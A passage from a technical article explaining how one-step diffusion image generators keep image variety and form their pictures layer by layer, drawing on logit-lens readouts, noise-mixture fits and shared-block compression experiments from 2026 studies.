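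Training can also prevent the loss of variety. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) gives the first step its own target, taken from the teacher's early trajectory, and trains only the later steps by distribution matching. In Tang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, this method nearly matched their repair on variety, but its FID was much worse, 43.3 against 33.5. On the next version of the model, the two methods were about equal on both measures.

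*It's Never Too Late* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts a set of starting noises until the resulting pictures differ more from each other. On FLUX-schnell, an official few-step version of FLUX.1, this raised a variety score from 0.197 to 0.285 without worsening FID.

### Does the trajectory continue inside the network?

A one-step network could still compute a trajectory internally. Suppose a network for the two-point dataset has three blocks, and each carries out one step of the sampler that visits σ = 10, 1 and 0.3. From x = 8, the states after the blocks would be 0.87, 0.75 and 1.00, as in the three-step run. Another network could leave the input almost unchanged until its last block and make the whole jump there. Both networks produce the same output, so we have to look at the states between the blocks to tell them apart.

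Asiimwe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models*, a study from Princeton, did this for image generators. The last part of a transformer is an output head, which turns the final activations into a velocity. They applied the same head to the activations h_i after every block i and skipped the remaining blocks:

v_i = head(h_i)

picture_i = x_t − t · v_i

The second line is the usual conversion from velocity to clean image. The method needs no training and leaves the generator unchanged. It adapts the logit lens, which reads out a language model's next-word prediction after each layer.

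The pictures read out from FLUX-schnell and from a one-step MeanFlow model became sharper from block to block. Asiimwe and colleagues measured the distance from each picture to the final one and found that the average over 32 images fell fairly steadily through the network. The distance also fell fairly steadily in a small test in which they distilled a 64-step model of eight clusters of points into one step.

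The output head was trained only on the last block's activations, so earlier activations might just become more compatible with it from block to block. As a check, a separate linear map, fitted to reproduce the final prediction and applied to every block of FLUX-schnell, gave nearly the same curve. With a random map, the distance stayed close to its maximum until the last few blocks. The activations therefore approach their final values specifically along directions that matter for the picture.

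### A different schedule from the one in training

Approaching the final picture is not necessarily denoising. Asiimwe and colleagues therefore tested whether each picture is a mixture of the final picture and the starting noise:

picture_i ≈ a_i × (final picture) + b_i × (starting noise)

Each block has one pair of numbers for all images, fitted on 179 images and tested on 77 others. For MeanFlow, the average error was about 0.10, where 1 is the error from using the final picture as the guess at every block. The fit was also good for FLUX-schnell and a shortcut model.

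On the straight path used in training, a and b lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. At block 4 of the 12-block MeanFlow model, a was 2.18 and b was −6.04. Converting back gives a velocity of 7.04 × (starting noise) − 2.18 × (final picture), while the correct velocity is the noise minus the picture. The noise part of the velocity is therefore about seven times too large at block 4, and the later blocks bring it down. The negative b also means that block 4 doesn't correspond to a partly denoised image, which would contain a positive amount of noise. The blocks refine the picture, but they don't go through the same noise levels as a sampler.

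As a control, Asiimwe and colleagues used a drifting model, whose training involves no noise levels. Recognisable pictures appeared mainly in its later blocks. Its noise coefficient was close to zero at every block, and the average error of the fit was 0.47. They conclude that the layer organisation seen in the other models comes from training across noise levels.

The control is weaker than it looks because the two models output different things. The drifting model's head outputs the image directly, while MeanFlow's outputs a velocity, which contains the starting noise. MeanFlow, unlike the drifting model, therefore has to preserve the noise until its last block. Asiimwe and colleagues found that the models' different normalisation layers didn't explain the contrast, but their check doesn't cover the difference in outputs.

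They also compared the student's blocks with the teacher's steps, not with the teacher's blocks. *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) reports that in diffusion transformers that sample in many steps, the internal maps also become cleaner with depth within each step. The student may therefore have inherited a progression already present in every run of its teacher, in which case distillation did not move the denoising into the layers.

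*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) applied the logit lens to text diffusion models at every layer and every step. Predictions formed gradually across layers and steps in two small models, but appeared abruptly at particular layers in two large ones, Dream and LLaDA.

### Denoising and then adding noise back

When Asiimwe and colleagues ran FLUX-schnell and SANA-Sprint in four steps, the picture sharpened from block to block within each step. By the end of the first step, the clean picture was already close to the final one, in line with what Gandikota and Bau saw in their previews.

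MeanFlow and shortcut models take as input the noise level they should jump to. If that level is zero, the picture sharpens through the last block. If it is higher, the middle blocks show a cleaner picture than the one requested, and the last blocks add noise back.

The reason may be that Euler's update mixes the current state with the denoiser's output, and only the proportions depend on the destination. In the two-point example, with x = 8 and σ = 10, the denoiser's output is 0.08 for every destination, and jumping to σ = 5, 1 or 0.3 gives 4.04, 0.87 or 0.32. A network that has to handle every possible destination can therefore estimate the clean picture first and then mix in the right amount of the noisy input. MeanFlow needs a further correction that depends on the length of the jump, but the estimate of the clean picture is still shared. This explanation fits the pattern, though Asiimwe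 and colleagues didn't test it by changing anything inside the network.

### Replacing all the layers with one

If the blocks carry out successive stages of one process, a single block that takes the current stage as an input might replace them all. Asiimwe and colleagues trained such a block to reproduce the activations after every block of a MeanFlow model, using only random noise and class labels. The new block runs once for each block it replaces. In an optional second step, they trained it further to reduce the Fréchet distance directly.

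| Model | Parameters | FID | FID after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large MeanFlow, 24 blocks | 459 million | 4.0 | – |
| One shared block | 27.6 million | 11.7 | 4.9 |
| Two shared blocks | 46.5 million | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Smaller MeanFlow, 12 blocks | 131 million | 6.2 | – |
| One shared block | 16.0 million | 15.6 | 8.2 |
| Drifting model, 12 blocks | 132.7 million | 1.75 | – |
| One shared block | 15.8 million | 47.1 | – |

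The last column favours the compressed models, because only they received the further training, which optimises nearly the same quantity that FID measures. In the FID column before it, compression to one shared block made FID two and a half to three times worse for the MeanFlow models and 27 times worse for the drifting model.

That gap supports the idea that MeanFlow's layers do more uniform work. But the drifting model's activations grow about 141-fold in size from the first block to the last, compared with 23-fold for MeanFlow, so Asiimwe and colleagues had to change the training and match only the direction of the activations. The result shows that this method fails on a drifting model, but another method might work.

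Compression saved memory but roughly doubled the computation per picture, because the shared block still runs 24 times and the compressed model needs two guidance passes where the original needs one. After the further training, versions with two shared blocks, retrained to take longer strides, reached an FID of 5.25 with 12 runs and 6.11 with 8. The version with 8 runs uses about two-thirds of the original's computation. Running the 24-stage model with 12 strides, without retraining, gave an FID of 475.

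Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A one-step generation model with a Single-Layer Transformer*, had taken the idea further in January. They started from FreeFlow, a one-step model with 28 blocks and 675 million parameters, and trained one narrow shared block with 4.3 million parameters. They report the block's size, timings and sample pictures but no FID, so the quality of its own images is unknown.

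A small model can preview what FreeFlow will draw. It generates pictures from 100 starting noises in 56 milliseconds, a scoring function picks the best, and FreeFlow generates the final picture from that noise. The procedure takes 102 milliseconds, about as long as FreeFlow alone takes to generate two pictures. A one-step model has no intermediate states to help someone predict its output, and such a preview partly makes up for their absence.

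A single block isn't necessarily much easier to explain than 24, because it also receives the stage number and depends on it. Asiimwe and colleagues trained two otherwise identical shared-block models on CIFAR-10, and the FID was 21.3 with the stage number and 45.5 without it. The block computes something different at each stage, so anyone training an SAE on it has to choose between one dictionary for all stages and 24 separate ones, as with the steps of an ordinary sampler.

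### What the layer-by-layer pictures leave out

The output head shows the image the network would produce if it stopped at a given block. It doesn't show which activations produced that image, why the next block changed it, or which training images the change came from. Asiimwe and colleagues also didn't alter the activations at one block to see whether the final image changed as the readout would predict. Without such a test, a blurry dog after block 6 may show something the later blocks use, or only an average over the images that are still possible, as with a preview from an ordinary sampler.

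The SAE experiments on SDXL Turbo supply some of the missing evidence, because they did alter activations. Surkov and colleagues suggest, as a preliminary hypothesis, that the downsampling block sets the composition and the upsampling blocks add first detail, then colour and texture. Many-step samplers settle these properties in the same order, but over successive steps rather than successive blocks. Both studies give researchers places to inspect and edit inside the network when there is no sequence of steps to work with.

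Biroli and colleagues' copying test, which measures how much of a picture is still undecided, has no such replacement in a one-step network. The test relies on fresh noise, but a one-step network draws none between its blocks, so the starting noise determines everything from the first block on. A researcher could add noise to the activations, but the network never saw such activations in training, so its response might reveal little about how it normally works. Using fewer steps therefore hides part of the process. The layers still partly show the stages by which the picture forms, but there are no longer critical windows in which one state can lead to different pictures.
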